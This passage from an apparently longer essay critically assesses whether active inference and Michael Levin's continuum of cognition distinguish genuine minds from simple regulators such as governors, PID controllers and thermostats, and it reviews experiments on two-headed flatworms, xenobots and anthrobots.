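| 1.5 | 1.5 | 18.5 °C | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 17.75 °C | 0.75 |

Under all three descriptions, the controller turns up the heating at the same rate, as long as the estimate settles much faster than the heating changes. Watching the heater therefore can't show whether the controller "believes" that the room is almost warm enough, as in the first description, or more than two degrees too cold, as in the third.

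### The governor as active inference

Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020) apply the same method to the governor in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*. The reading is the angle of the arms, the action works through the steam valve, and the set-point is the angle at which the engine runs steadily under its present load. Their model also contains an expectation that the angle returns to the set-point at a rate α. They make α very large. As with a very large ρ, the estimate then coincides with the set-point, and the action changes in proportion to −(y − d). The result is the textbook equation for how the engine's speed changes near steady running.

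The match is exact partly because Baltieri and colleagues choose the constants to produce it. They set the sensor precision equal to a ratio of two properties of the engine and fix the effect of action on the angle "for convenience". The set-point is also odd, because in active inference it represents what the agent prefers, but here the load determines it. If a mill owner connects another machine to the engine, the governor acquires a "preference" for a lower angle.

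The new equation also leaves out something that engineers badly needed to know. It has the angle respond directly to the action, so every error dies away. Real governors sometimes made the engine surge and slow in growing swings, a problem that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell analysed in 1868. The full mechanical equations imply that the engine settles only if

b × I / m > 2G / ω,

where b is the friction on the arms, I the flywheel's resistance to changes of speed, m the mass of a ball, G the load and ω the steady speed. An engineer can therefore cure the swings by adding friction or fitting a heavier flywheel. Baltieri and colleagues mention in a footnote that the system has to meet the usual stability criteria, which they take from the older mechanics. Their free-energy equation does not supply them.

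They conclude that looking for the generative model inside the governor would be "a category mistake", because the model's noise terms and large α are an observer's assumptions and correspond to no part of the machine. They liken it to explaining the force between two electrons by having one electron calculate its distance from the other. They also point out that one could equally call the engine the agent and the governor its environment, which is the same symmetry that let us describe the pond as having beliefs about the bacterium. They value the mathematics as a common language for control theory, psychology and cybernetics. One result it connects is Ashby and Roger Conant's 1970 theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system.

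Seth and colleagues accept much of this. In their view, the governor *is* a model of its environment to an outside observer, but it does not *have* a model that it uses to make inferences. They think brains probably do have models, and they suggest that attributing a model to a system is warranted if doing so leads to new, testable predictions. Attributing one to the governor does not, because mechanics already predicts what it does. The three heating controllers behave identically, but an engineer who opened one and found a component whose voltage tracked 19.25 would have evidence that it stores an estimate.

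In *A tale of two densities*, Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019) argue that a generative model functions as a control system, which selects actions that keep an organism within its normal bounds. On this view, the governor's control mechanism can count as its model, so there is no puzzle about where the model is located. But calling the governor a model then adds little to saying that it regulates the engine.

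### The rule that runs most of industry

More than 90 per cent of industrial controllers use a rule called PID control (proportional-integral-derivative) or a version of it without the last term. The rule adds up three responses to the error e, the set-point minus the reading:

control = kp × e + ki × (sum of e over time) + kd × (rate of change of e).

The proportional term responds to the present error. On its own, it would always leave a room with an open window slightly too cold, because the heating stays on only while there is some error. The integral term keeps growing until that remaining error is gone, and the derivative term damps the swings in temperature. The three gains, kp, ki and kd, set the strength of each response, and choosing them well is the hard part of the engineer's job.

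Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *PID Control as a Process of Active Inference with Linear Generative Models*, derive the whole rule from free energy. They give the controller three readings: the variable itself, its rate of change, and the rate at which that rate changes. Each reading contributes a prediction error like the one in the heating example, and the three errors produce the three terms. The gains equal the precisions that the model assigns to the readings, so the controller responds more strongly to errors in readings that the model treats as more reliable.

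The derivation requires the model to include some strange assumptions. One is that the world returns to the set-point almost at once; in the simulations, α is 100,000. Another is that an action changes all three readings by the same amount, which cannot be true of both a car's speed and its acceleration. Baltieri and Buckley acknowledge the second problem but argue that a model can be inaccurate and still be good enough for control. *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference* (2019) supports this with a controller that reaches its target even though its estimates are far from the truth and an outside force missing from its model disturbs it.

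A driver who believed the car was already at the right speed would leave the pedal alone. The active-inference controller presses it because its estimate stays near the target while the reading does not. Its "belief" therefore functions as a desire or a set-point, which is not how beliefs usually work.

Baltieri and Buckley tested their version on a simulated car climbing a 4-degree slope with a target speed of 10 km/h. After 150 seconds, a disturbance such as a gust of wind changed the car's speed. The controller's model did not include this disturbance, but the controller brought the car back to the target speed after a short transition, as an ordinary controller with an integral term would.

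Engineers often want a controller to react quickly to a gust but change smoothly when someone selects a new speed, and these two responses can be hard to adjust separately. The free-energy version offers a way to do so, because the precision of the sensors governs the response to a gust and the precision of the model's expectations governs the response to a new target speed. When Baltieri and Buckley varied only the precision of the expectations, the cars responded to a gust in the same way but differed in how quickly they slowed when the target dropped from 13 to 10 km/h.

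The other result is a method for choosing the gains. Since the gains are precisions, the controller can adjust them by the same descent on free energy. Baltieri and Buckley ran 20 cars with randomly chosen starting values, first with fixed gains and then with gains that adapted until just before the gust. With adaptation, the total error accumulated before a car regained its target speed was clearly smaller and almost the same for every car. But the cars' speed and acceleration fluctuated more, because a more responsive controller also responds to sensor noise. The comparison was with the same cars left untuned, so it does not show whether the method beats the tuning rules engineers already use.

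*Predictive Coding* (2021) describes a similar benefit of the equivalence, which makes the hidden assumptions of PID control explicit, so an engineer who knows more about the system can replace them with better ones. The charge of redescription is therefore too strong if it means that the new vocabulary is useless, since it suggested ways to tune and extend a controller. But neither method depends on the controller having beliefs, and an engineer could use both while regarding the precisions as adjustable numbers.

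### Is there a line between real and apparent cognition?

Some proponents agree that the principle does not separate governors from minds, and they count this in its favour. Ramstead, Friston and co-authors (2023) write in *On Bayesian mechanics* that "we cannot construct a useful demarcation between *bona fide* cognition and dynamics" that only look cognitive. They are commenting on Levin's work, but they present the claim as a consequence of the free-energy principle. The principle covers people, developing tissues, chemical patterns and, on a suitable timescale, stones. They add that, within this framework, any conclusive statement about which things are living or conscious should be considered impossible.

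One of their arguments is that a principled line would bring back *élan vital*, the life force that the philosopher Henri Bergson proposed in 1907, because learning and action would then seem to obey different laws from those that govern a stone. This does not follow. If a mechanic disconnects the linkage of a Watt governor, the balls and the valve obey the same laws as before, but the machine no longer regulates anything because its parts are arranged differently. Someone can likewise think that cognition requires a particular arrangement without believing in a special substance or force.

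They also argue that nobody can distinguish a system that performs inference from one that only looks as if it does "without, that is, breaking the blanket itself". This is correct for an observer who must stay outside, as the three heating controllers illustrate. But mechanics take governors apart, and neuroscientists put electrodes into brains. Ramstead and co-authors can answer that an electrode only provides more measurements, from which the scientist still has to infer what is there. But scientists have to infer every other distinction from measurements too, and biologists still distinguish the inside of a cell from the outside.

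Friston had earlier hoped for a more selective account. In *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness* (2020), he, Wiese and Hobson set out to explain how physical forces could cause beliefs, in terms precise enough to distinguish systems and artefacts that have a basis for a mind from those that don't. The two positions are compatible if this distinction depends on a condition beyond the principle itself. Defenders of the principle have proposed at least two such conditions.

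### Mere and adaptive active inference

*The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr, Friston and colleagues, 2018) starts from the worry that the principle is "over-broad and thereby explanatorily empty" as an account of autonomy. Its example is a pair of pendulum clocks hanging from the same movable beam. Each clock shakes the beam slightly, the beam nudges the other clock, and the two come to swing in step. The beam is their Markov blanket, and the state of one pendulum carries information about the other's, so each can count as inferring the other. The paper calls this mere active inference. The clocks are not autonomous, because they cannot alter their relation to the world and are "enslaved" by the here and now.

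Adaptive active inference requires a generative model with temporal depth, one that covers the future consequences of different actions. The system compares possible courses of action and chooses the one with the least expected free energy. An animal that can't swim, for example, has to avoid the edge of a fast river without ever having fallen in, so its model must include what would happen if it went closer. Kirchhoff and colleagues suggest that a pendulum with such a model would jump from beam to beam, looking for one whose tiny movements indicated the presence of another pendulum.

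By this standard, the Watt governor and the PID controller belong in the same category as clocks, because both respond to errors that already exist and neither compares possible futures. This distinction is real and answers the complaint that active inference puts every system on the same level.

The distinction between mere and adaptive active inference fits living things less well than Kirchhoff and colleagues suppose. They argue that organisms must have temporally deep models because they monitor and correct disturbances to the variables that keep them alive. But a PID controller also monitors and corrects disturbances, with no model of the future consequences of its actions. Baltieri and Buckley point out that biologists now use this same type of control to explain how bacteria move toward food. If such feedback is enough for adaptive active inference, the cruise controller qualifies.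 If it is not, this bacterial behaviour is mere active inference, and anyone defending the distinction has to find a temporally deep model elsewhere in the cell.

Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy, in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, accept the second option. They object to accounts so liberal that even bacteria count as cognitive, and they reserve cognition for organisms that can detach from the present and consider what would happen if they acted differently. Researchers who use active inference therefore disagree about whether it can support any such distinction.

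If agents are defined as systems that plan, some ordinary machines count as agents. Suppose a heating controller has a model in which the heating warms the house by 2 °C an hour. The house is at 17 °C, and the owner wants it at 20 °C by seven in the morning. The controller simulates several starting times and selects half past five. In this approach, which engineers call model predictive control, the controller simulates several options, takes the first step of the best one, and then repeats the calculation with new readings. *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (2021) reports that many classical planning algorithms can be interpreted as variational inference.

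Kirchhoff and colleagues could insist that the controller must also take uncertainty into account, since expected free energy includes it. A programmer can add this, for instance by having the controller briefly switch on the heating at night to measure how fast the house warms. The simulated agent that explored a picture of a face through a small window was a computer program, and it already met this requirement. The adaptive grade therefore excludes the governor but not a controller with a planning module.

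A defender can accept this result and, with some justification, call the planning controller an agent of a limited kind. The controller switches on at half past five, before the owner's deadline has passed and before there is any error to correct. An observer could predict this from the controller's model and goal, but not from the current temperature and set-point alone. Unlike the governor, the controller therefore meets the test that Seth and colleagues propose for describing a system as having a model. This does not show that the controller is autonomous in the way an organism is. The owner chose both the temperature and the deadline, and nothing happens to the controller if the house stays cold.

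### Strange particles

The second condition concerns what a system can register about its own actions. In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2023), Friston, Da Costa and colleagues sort systems with Markov blankets, which they call particles whatever their size, into several kinds. In a strange particle, active states influence internal states only through their effects on the senses. The system's own actions are therefore hidden causes that it has to infer, like events in the outside world. A person who reaches for a cup in the dark, for example, learns where the hand is from signals in the muscles and skin. Friston and his co-authors suggest that such a system will appear to have agency, because it will look as if it has beliefs about what it is doing and acts on them.

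The Watt governor seems to fail this condition because a rigid linkage joins its arms to its valve, so any force on the valve also acts on the arms. A planning controller can easily meet the condition if the designer withholds the heating valve's position from the part of the program that estimates the state of the house. That part must then infer from the temperature whether the valve has opened, which is a sensible design if valves sometimes stick.

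The condition may not even require planning. In Baltieri and Buckley's simulated car, the equation that updates the estimate contains the sensor readings and the target speed, but not the action. Judged only by which variables influence which, the cruise controller's own action is already hidden from it. Friston and his co-authors could reply that a strange particle must also have beliefs about its actions. But by the principle's own definition of belief, the car has a belief about its throttle too. A stricter definition might exclude that belief, but that definition would have to come from outside the principle.

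An engineer could also reverse the classification by feeding the throttle signal into the equation for the estimate, so that the controller is no longer strange. With α at 100,000, the estimate would still stay close to the target, and the car would drive much as before.

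## What does Levin mean by a continuum of cognition?

Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, thinks that cognition comes in degrees, from the thermostat to the human being and perhaps beyond, with no sharp line between agents and simple controllers. Friston and his colleagues, by contrast, have looked for a condition, such as planning, that would separate the two. For Levin, the useful questions about any system are how much cognition it has and what kind. His main examples are growing and regenerating bodies, in which cells with no brain build a complicated structure and often complete it even after an experimenter has interfered. This work belongs to diverse intelligence, the research programme that looks for problem-solving in cells, tissues, swarms and machines as well as in brains.

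### Selves and their goals

In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019), Levin defines an individual, or Self, as a set of parts that work together toward a goal, in the cybernetic sense. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022) adds that a Self spends energy to reach particular states despite uncertainty, its own limitations and outside interference. A marble in a bowl is not a Self by this definition, because it has no energy supply and a pebble in its path will stop it.

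Levin gives two more signs of a Self. It has memories that none of its parts have, and a trainer can reward or punish it as a whole. When a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food, cells in its paw touch the lever and cells in its gut absorb the food, but only the rat connects the two events.

A thermostat has no such memories, but Levin still calls simple homeostatic circuits the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity, meaning the smallest thing that has any. A thermos flask doesn't qualify, because thermodynamics completely explains how it keeps soup hot and lemonade cold, and a theory of how it "knows" which to do would not help anyone build a better flask.

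*Mind Everywhere* (Levin and Resnik, 2026) is the most recent full statement of the view. To count as intelligent to any degree, a system needs persistence, which keeps it working toward a goal despite difficulties, and plasticity, which lets it reach the goal from different starting points. A thermostat has both, and a lump of granite has neither. Levin and Resnik list over two dozen features, including learning, planning, language and morality, and more intelligent agents have more of them. They call the thermostat an agent, but accept that biologists may explain homeostasis best without mentioning agency.

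Levin follows the psychologist William James in defining intelligence as the capacity to reach a goal by different means. A dog on the wrong side of a fence from its food, for example, has to move away from the food to get round the fence. Levin extends this idea from physical space to any set of possibilities. A growing tissue passes through a series of possible shapes, and a cell through possible patterns of gene activity. In these spaces too, he says, a more intelligent system is better at accepting a temporary setback to reach a better state later.

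### The cognitive light cone

Levin compares very different Selves by plotting the size of their goals on a graph, with time on one axis and all three dimensions of space on the other. He calls the region that a system's goals can cover its cognitive light cone. The name comes from relativity, where an event's light cone contains everything that it could influence or that could have influenced it.

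A bacterium swimming toward sugar compares the present concentration with the concentration a few seconds ago. Its goals concern the fluid right around it and the next few moments. A dog remembers much more, but Levin thinks nobody could get it to care about what will happen in two weeks or several miles away. Human goals can extend beyond the person's lifetime and cover the whole planet, and Levin mentions people who worry about the eventual fate of the sun.

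The 2019 paper defines the cone by the events that a system can measure and try to affect. Levin's 2022 paper clarifies that the cone represents the size of a system's goals, not the range of its senses. For example, a camera on a telescope registers light from distant galaxies but has no goals involving them.

The hard part is deciding what the goal is. Suppose a squirrel buries a nut in October and eats it in January. Its cone extends months into the future if its goal is to have food in winter, but only a few minutes if its goal is to bury whatever nut it is holding. An experimenter could empty the store in front of the squirrel and see whether it makes up the loss, but without such a test, the size of the cone depends on how the observer describes the behaviour. A larger cone also doesn't always mean more sophistication, since few people would rank a thermostat that heats a concert hall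 above a tick, even though it controls a larger space. Levin allows for extra dimensions on the graph, such as the capacity for learning, which would help with cases like this.

### Rewiring, set-points, training and reasons

Levin also ranks systems by the most efficient way to change what they do. He calls this scale the axis of persuadability and illustrates it with four kinds of system.

| System | What works on it | What the person changing it has to know |
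|---|---|---|
| Mechanical clock | Rebuilding or rewiring it | How its parts work |
| Thermostat | Changing the set-point | How to change the set-point, but not how the system reaches it |
| Animal | Training | What it finds rewarding or unpleasant |
| Human being | Giving reasons | Which arguments the person will understand and accept |

Suppose someone wants a pigeon to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts. A neuroscientist doing this by rewiring would have to read the image from the bird's neurons, classify it, and drive other neurons to make the bird peck the right button. A trainer only needs to reward correct choices, because the pigeon's brain already handles the seeing, classifying and pecking.

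Levin's approach is a variant of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which an observer treats a system as having beliefs and desires if doing so helps to predict it. Levin gives more weight to control. He holds that experimenters should test which method gives the most control for the least effort and knowledge, rather than choosing one in advance based on the system's material or origin. For example, attributing hopes to a thermostat doesn't help an observer control it, but an observer who treats a pigeon as clockwork will never manage to control the bird.

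A pigeon's place on the scale depends partly on the experimenter's tools. A cheap and precise brain implant might make rewiring the easiest way to control the pigeon, which would then move down the scale without having changed. Levin accepts that such estimates are relative to the observer. An engineer can still use the scale to choose a method, but this relativity makes it less convincing as a measure of how much cognition the pigeon has.

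Usefulness may also be a poor guide to whether a goal is real. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, point out that "the heart is for pumping blood" can stand in for a book's worth of fluid mechanics and cell biology, but they do not conclude that hearts have goals. They add that talk of goals can mislead, as when biologists believed that worker bees existed to serve the queen and so overlooked how much the workers control her.

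Levin and Resnik go further and hold that if the tools of behavioural science lead to fruitful research on plant roots or bacterial colonies, scientists should accept the roots and colonies as "bona fide" subjects of behavioural science. This seems right for the particular ability that a tool depends on. If training changes how a plant root responds, and the experimenter has ruled out simpler causes such as damage or fatigue, the root has learned something. But this gives no reason to think it has the other abilities of trainable animals.

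### How cells pool their goals

A single cell keeps its own chemistry within limits, so its goal is roughly the size of a cell. Levin's central biological hypothesis is about how evolution enlarged that goal. Many cells connect to their neighbours through gap junctions, tiny channels that let ions and small molecules pass directly from one cell's interior to the next. A cell can respond to a signal that arrives at its outer surface as something external, but a molecule that comes through a gap junction is identical to the cell's own molecules. The cell therefore responds to its neighbour's condition as if it were its own. Levin calls this a "wiping of ownership".

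Gap junctions also link cells electrically. Every cell has a voltage across its membrane, and connected cells affect one another's voltages, so a tissue can hold a pattern of voltages that no single cell could. Levin proposes that some of these patterns act as set-points for anatomy, meaning that cells grow and rearrange themselves until the body matches the pattern, and then stop. For instance, a salamander that loses a leg grows a new one of the right size, although no single cell has a goal on the scale of a leg.

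Stress, by which Levin means a system's response to being away from its set-point, helps to coordinate the cells. He suggests that if a developing organ is in the wrong place, its cells give off stress signals that disturb their neighbours. The neighbours can reduce the disturbance by moving aside, which helps correct the body's shape even though they have no information about the shape as a whole.

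Levin interprets cancer as this process in reverse. When its gap junctions close, a cell loses contact with the network and treats the rest of the body as its environment. Its goal shrinks from maintaining an organ to maintaining one cell. The goal's time span also shrinks, from the decades over which tissues repair the body to perhaps a year, by which time the tumour may have killed its host and itself. Levin writes that cancer cells are no more selfish than healthy ones, since both work only for themselves, but that a healthy cell has a larger self.

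That stretches the meaning of "selfish". In a human embryo, the cells between the fingers die on schedule, and their deaths are selfish only if the self is the whole embryo. The account still leads to a testable prediction. Disrupting electrical communication should make cells behave like cancer cells even if their genes are undamaged, and restoring it should suppress tumours even if the genetic damage remains. Levin cites experiments on tadpoles that support both parts. But a biologist who thought of gap junctions as channels for signals that restrain growth could make much the same prediction, so the results support the electrical mechanism more than they support describing it in terms of goals and selves.

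### Scoring intelligence against blind search

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, propose a way to put a number on intelligence. They describe a problem by the states that a system can be in, the moves it can make, the moves that physical limits rule out, the value of each state to the system, and how far ahead the system looks. They then compare the system with one that moves at random through the same possibilities:

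K = log₁₀(cost of blind search / cost for the system).

A K of 0 means the system does no better than chance, and each additional point means it is ten times more efficient.

One of their cases is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that crawls toward the source of a chemical signal. In this example, the source is 100 micrometres away, about ten times the length of the cell. Without a signal, the amoeba wanders, and measurements of its tracks give a spreading rate D of 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute. A random walk takes roughly L²/D to cover a distance L, which here is 250 to 333 minutes, or 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. Chis-Ciure and Levin put the time for an amoeba that follows the signal at about 100 seconds. The ratio of the two times is therefore 150 to 200, which gives a K between 2.18 and 2.30.

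Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that another common formula for the random walk, L²/2D, halves the blind time and lowers K to between 1.88 and 2.00. Their figure of 100 seconds for the amoeba to travel 100 micrometres also looks too short, because they say elsewhere that it pushes out a bulge of about 3 micrometres roughly every 15 seconds. At that rate the journey would take 500 seconds, and K would be about 1.5 with the original formula. The amoeba still beats chance by a factor of more than ten under any of these assumptions.

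But a sinking glass bead has a K of about 2.3, as high as the amoeba's. A bead a thousandth of a millimetre across sinks 100 micrometres through water in about two minutes, while the random jostling of water molecules would take more than six hours to move it that far. Chis-Ciure and Levin could answer that gravity belongs in the baseline, as one of the physical limits on how the bead moves, which would make its score zero. But the formula for K does not settle which influences count as part of the environment and which as the system's own skill, so someone still has to decide. An obstacle would distinguish the two better than the score does, because the bead would come to rest on it, whereas the amoeba can crawl round it.

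Their other case is a flatworm, *Dugesia japonica*, whose head disintegrates in a solution of barium chloride. By day 37, the worm has grown a new head that tolerates barium, which Levin says these worms never meet in the wild. About 2,700 genes are more active or less active in the new head than in a normal one. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm has to change ten of them together. There are 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten genes from 2,700. If each of the worm's 100,000 or so stem cells tried a new combination every 30 hours, trying them all would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worm took 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, so K is about 21.

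Chis-Ciure and Levin call this estimate conservative, but the number ten is an assumption and not a measurement. Repeating their calculation with other numbers gives very different scores:

| Genes that have to change | Possible combinations | Time to try them all | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 million | 46 days | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 41 million years | 8.6 |
| 10 | 5.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.9 × 10²⁰ years | 21 |

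If changing two genes were enough, the worm would do hardly better than chance. The calculation also assumes that only one combination works. If a million combinations worked, K would fall by about six.

Moreover, cells inherit circuits that switch on particular genes in response to particular kinds of stress, so they don't choose genes at random. Levin himself suggests that the worm's cells may recognise the effects of barium as overexcitation, a problem that their ancestors often faced. If so, much of the search had already happened through evolution before the experiment began.

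Chis-Ciure and Levin write that K is "only as good as the null model", meaning the blind baseline. The method requires researchers to state their assumptions openly. The two see this as a strength, and it does make the assumptions easy to check. But they also want to place amoebas, flatworms and mammalian brains on a single scale. An amoeba's score of 2, based on a random walk across a dish, and a flatworm's score of 21, based on a count of gene combinations, do not show that the worm is 19 orders of magnitude more intelligent. Chis-Ciure and Levin also concede that a high K alone does not amount to cognition in the philosopher Fred Adams's fuller sense, which requires that a system represent the world and be able to misrepresent it.

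### Gradual change and sharp lines

Levin supports the continuum with an argument from gradual change. Every human being began as a single cell, and there is no moment when an embryo without preferences becomes one with them. Evolution is also gradual, so no parents without cognition had offspring with full cognition. Engineers can now create further intermediate cases by combining living cells with electronics. Levin imagines a series that runs from a person whose body is 5 per cent robotic to a robot that is 5 per cent human brain cells, and asks where in the series true cognition would stop. He holds that no percentage could be the right answer because there is no dividing line.

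However, a vague boundary can separate clear cases. No particular minute turns day into night, but noon is clearly day and midnight is clearly night. Levin's argument shows that some systems will be hard to classify, but others may still have no cognition at all. Gradual causes can also have sudden effects, as when water that has stayed liquid below 0 °C suddenly freezes.

Levin accepts that systems differ greatly, and he could reply that nobody has found a sudden transition of this kind in cognition. That is a reasonable challenge to anyone who believes in a sharp threshold. It has less force against a critic who thinks the boundary is real but blurred.

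Bourrat and Barron offer such a boundary for biology. They propose imagining that an entity is moved from its place to somewhere else in its normal environment. If it can maintain itself and reproduce there, it is a candidate for having goals. Most organisms and many cells pass. Genes, hearts and most tissues fail because they work only in a particular position within something larger. Some cases are borderline, such as stretches of DNA that can copy themselves around the genome only if other stretches supply the enzymes. Bourrat and Barron admit that the choice of a normal environment is partly arbitrary. The test still gives a definite answer in many cases, and it excludes most of the tissues and organs to which Levin attributes goals.

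Levin and Resnik also draw a boundary when they include the thermostat and exclude granite. Some things fall in between, such as a metal strip that bends as the room warms but switches nothing on or off, so their classification relies on clear cases on either side of a blurred boundary. They place that boundary at feedback toward a set-point, which they count as enough for some degree of agency, while Bourrat and Barron also ask whether the system can keep itself in existence.

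### Minds from a Platonic space

Levin's more recent claims are much more speculative. In *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness*, a short essay on his blog, he writes that consciousness "goes all the way down". He also says his group has found signs of what he is describing in very simple computer programs, citing its work on sorting algorithms, which put lists in order.

Levin sets out the theory behind these remarks in his preprint *Ingressing Minds* (2025). He starts from the view, common among mathematicians, that people discover mathematical truths rather than invent them. The value of the number *e*, for example, would be the same if the constants of physics were different. He infers that patterns exist in a non-physical "Platonic space" and influence what happens in the physical world. He suggests that this space contains minds as well as numbers and shapes. On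 this hypothesis, an embryo or a robot acts as a "pointer" through which a mind that already exists as a pattern enters the physical world, rather than producing the mind itself.

The notes to Levin's talk *Patterns of Form and Behavior Beyond Emergence*, on Thoughtforms Life, call the model speculative, and he acknowledges in the blog essay that such dualism is out of favour. The model is also hard to reconcile with his other recent work. Closer To Truth's *Levin’s Ingressing Minds from Platonic Space* describes the proposal as both dualist and panpsychist (the view that mind is present throughout nature), and quotes Levin as saying that some of the causes of mind and life lie "outside the physical world". Yet Levin and Resnik write that they are not defending panpsychism and that their approach is compatible with scientific materialism.

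The argument from mathematics to minds is weak. A mathematical truth can help to explain why a bridge stands without doing anything to the bridge. Levin avoids this objection by counting something as a cause if it gives the most insightful explanation of an event, but on that definition, calling a pattern a cause no longer implies that it acts on anything. His main evidence is that organisms assembled in the laboratory show abilities that evolution never selected for. But their cells have a long evolutionary history of moving, sticking together and signalling, so they will do something when an experimenter rearranges them.

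Levin plans to measure how much ability a system shows beyond what its builders or its evolutionary history put into it, and he would attribute the surplus to the Platonic space. The surplus might equally mean that the builders had underestimated their materials. How the surplus is explained doesn't affect his account of how cells build a body. Levin points out in his 2022 paper that biologists can test its hypotheses about electrical signalling without accepting that minds are everywhere.

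## Do the experiments show more than regulation?

Levin argues that experiments should decide how much cognition a system has, and both his group and Friston's collaborators have produced results that they count as evidence. The best-known results concern regrowing worms, swimming clumps of cells, simulated genes, lists of numbers and neurons in a dish. Explaining each result may require only a fixed set-point, a set-point that stays changed after an event moves it, or learning, in which the system changes its responses according to what it has encountered. Feedback and chemistry can produce all three, so an experiment can rule out simple regulation without showing that anything has beliefs or desires.

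### Flatworms with two heads

If the flatworm *Dugesia japonica* loses its head and tail, the trunk grows a new head at the front and a new tail at the back. In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017) kept freshly cut trunks for three days in octanol, which blocks the gap junctions between cells and washes out within a day. Three weeks after the cut, 25 per cent of 593 worms had a head at each end, 72 per cent looked normal, and the rest had irregular shapes without eyes.

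Durant and colleagues then cut the worms again in plain water. All 100 two-headed worms grew two heads again, and kept doing so through repeated cuts over several months. Of 155 normal-looking worms, 23 per cent also grew two heads, which untreated trunks of this size never do. Other laboratories had regarded such worms as cases in which a drug had failed to work.

In the normal-looking worms, head and tail genes were active in the usual places and stem cells were distributed as usual. In an untreated worm, cells near the head are less negatively charged inside than cells near the tail, but a voltage-sensitive dye showed that the treated worms had a second region of less negative cells at the tail end. To test whether this mattered, Durant and colleagues cut two-headed worms and gave them a drug that makes cells more negative. Of 102 worms, 34 per cent grew back with one head and stayed that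 way through at least four more cuts, while all 102 control worms stayed two-headed. Among normal-looking treated worms, the same drug reduced the proportion that grew a second head to 1 per cent.

Durant and colleagues conclude that the voltage pattern stores the body plan that a worm will build the next time it loses a part, which they call a pattern memory. The experiment shows that worms with the same genes can have different lasting targets, so a set-point fixed by the genome is not enough to explain the difference. But a light switch also stays where someone last put it, and tissue can stay in a state through positive feedback. Suppose a less negative voltage led cells to make more of the channels that keep the voltage less negative. The tail end would then have two stable states, and a brief disturbance could move it permanently from one to the other.

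The normal-looking worms are harder to describe as having a rewritten target. If octanol had given them a two-headed target, they should all grow two heads when cut, and if it had not, none should. Instead about a quarter do, and two pieces cut side by side from one worm can turn out differently. Durant and colleagues propose a model in which a signal running from head to tail normally suppresses this randomness and octanol disrupts the signal, which would mean that these worms have lost a memory rather than gained a new one.

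The starting signal may be chemical rather than electrical. According to *Does regeneration recapitulate phylogeny?*, biologists have established that the Wnt pathway, a chain of signalling proteins, lays down the worm's head-to-tail axis. Either an electrical difference or the transport of signalling molecules to the wound may trigger this pathway. *Bipolarity in planarians is not induced by space travel*, which disputes a related claim about worms sent into space, notes that blocking β-catenin, a protein in the pathway, also produces a head at both ends. It adds that one biologist found four two-headed worms in a single untreated culture of another species. Two heads alone are therefore weak evidence for any particular cause, and any conclusion depends heavily on the controls.

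Durant and colleagues accept that the voltage works through genes, but reply that Wnt models cannot yet explain why the change lasts, why the proportion is constant, or why a drug that alters voltage can reverse it. These are good reasons to include voltage in the explanation, but not to add an agent, because an electrical switch is as mechanical as a chemical one. The evidence is also limited, since the dye reaches only roughly the outer 50 micrometres of the worm, and Levin's group produced both these results and the earlier finding that two-headedness persists.

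Octanol also changes head shape. In a different flatworm, *Girardia dorotocephala*, brief treatment produced heads resembling those of three other species, with matching brain shapes and stem-cell distributions. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* reports these results and a computer simulation of cells and physical forces that reproduces the observed shapes. A target that a disturbance can shift among a few possibilities is enough to explain these results too.

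### Living robots from frog and human cells

Xenobots are small moving bodies that researchers make from frog embryo cells. For the first xenobots, in 2020, a computer program assembled virtual skin and heart cells into candidate shapes, and researchers built the most promising ones with fine instruments. *Extracellular Vesicles-Based Drug Delivery Systems* explains that the heart cells propel the body and that their arrangement sets its path in advance. In later work, frog skin cells formed moving spheres by themselves. *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* stresses that the same unaltered genome can therefore produce either a tadpole or a xenobot.

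In 2021 Blackiston and colleagues cut spherical xenobots about halfway through with a scalpel. *AI-Driven Control Strategies for Biomimetic Robotics* reports that cells moved toward the wound and its edges contracted, and within 15 minutes the wounds had closed and the bodies were round again. None of the xenobots died. *Mind the matter* reports that in another experiment that year, xenobots placed among loose frog stem cells pushed the cells into heaps, some of which developed into new xenobots similar in form and abilities to the old ones.

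The researchers who made xenobots disagree about what they are. In *Biological Robots*, Levin calls a xenobot a proto-organism, Joshua Bongard calls it a set of paths through the states that frog cells can reach, and Sam Kriegman calls it a reconfigurable organism, while Douglas Blackiston avoids the word. Kriegman writes that making one was essentially a matter of "sculpting the right material into the right shape". By contrast, *Wetware network-based AI* (2026) treats xenobots as evidence that cognition can exist without a nervous system, and attributes agency, persistence and goal-orientation to them.

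Kriegman's description accounts for most of what xenobots do. Heart cells contract on their own, and a lopsided arrangement of contracting cells will push a body in one direction. Replication is more striking, but anything that moves through a dish of loose particles can sweep them into heaps. Frog cells stick together when they meet, and a large enough heap develops the way other clumps of these cells do. This process doesn't require comparing the number of xenobots with a target.

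The healing is a better candidate for regulation, since the body returns to its earlier form after a disturbance. However, returning to a sphere is weak evidence of a stored target, because surface tension also pulls a divided drop of oil back into a ball. A stronger test would be to cut a xenobot with a less common shape and see whether it restored that shape.

Anthrobots extend the work to adult human cells. Each develops from a single cell of the airway lining, measures 30 to 500 micrometres across, and swims at 5 to 50 micrometres a second using cilia, the beating hairs that clear mucus from the windpipe. *Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells* introduced them in 2023 and tested whether xenobots depended on a frog's genome or on embryonic cells. Neither was necessary, since donors' cells that had spent four to eight decades in a flat airway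 lining formed moving bodies without any change to their genes.

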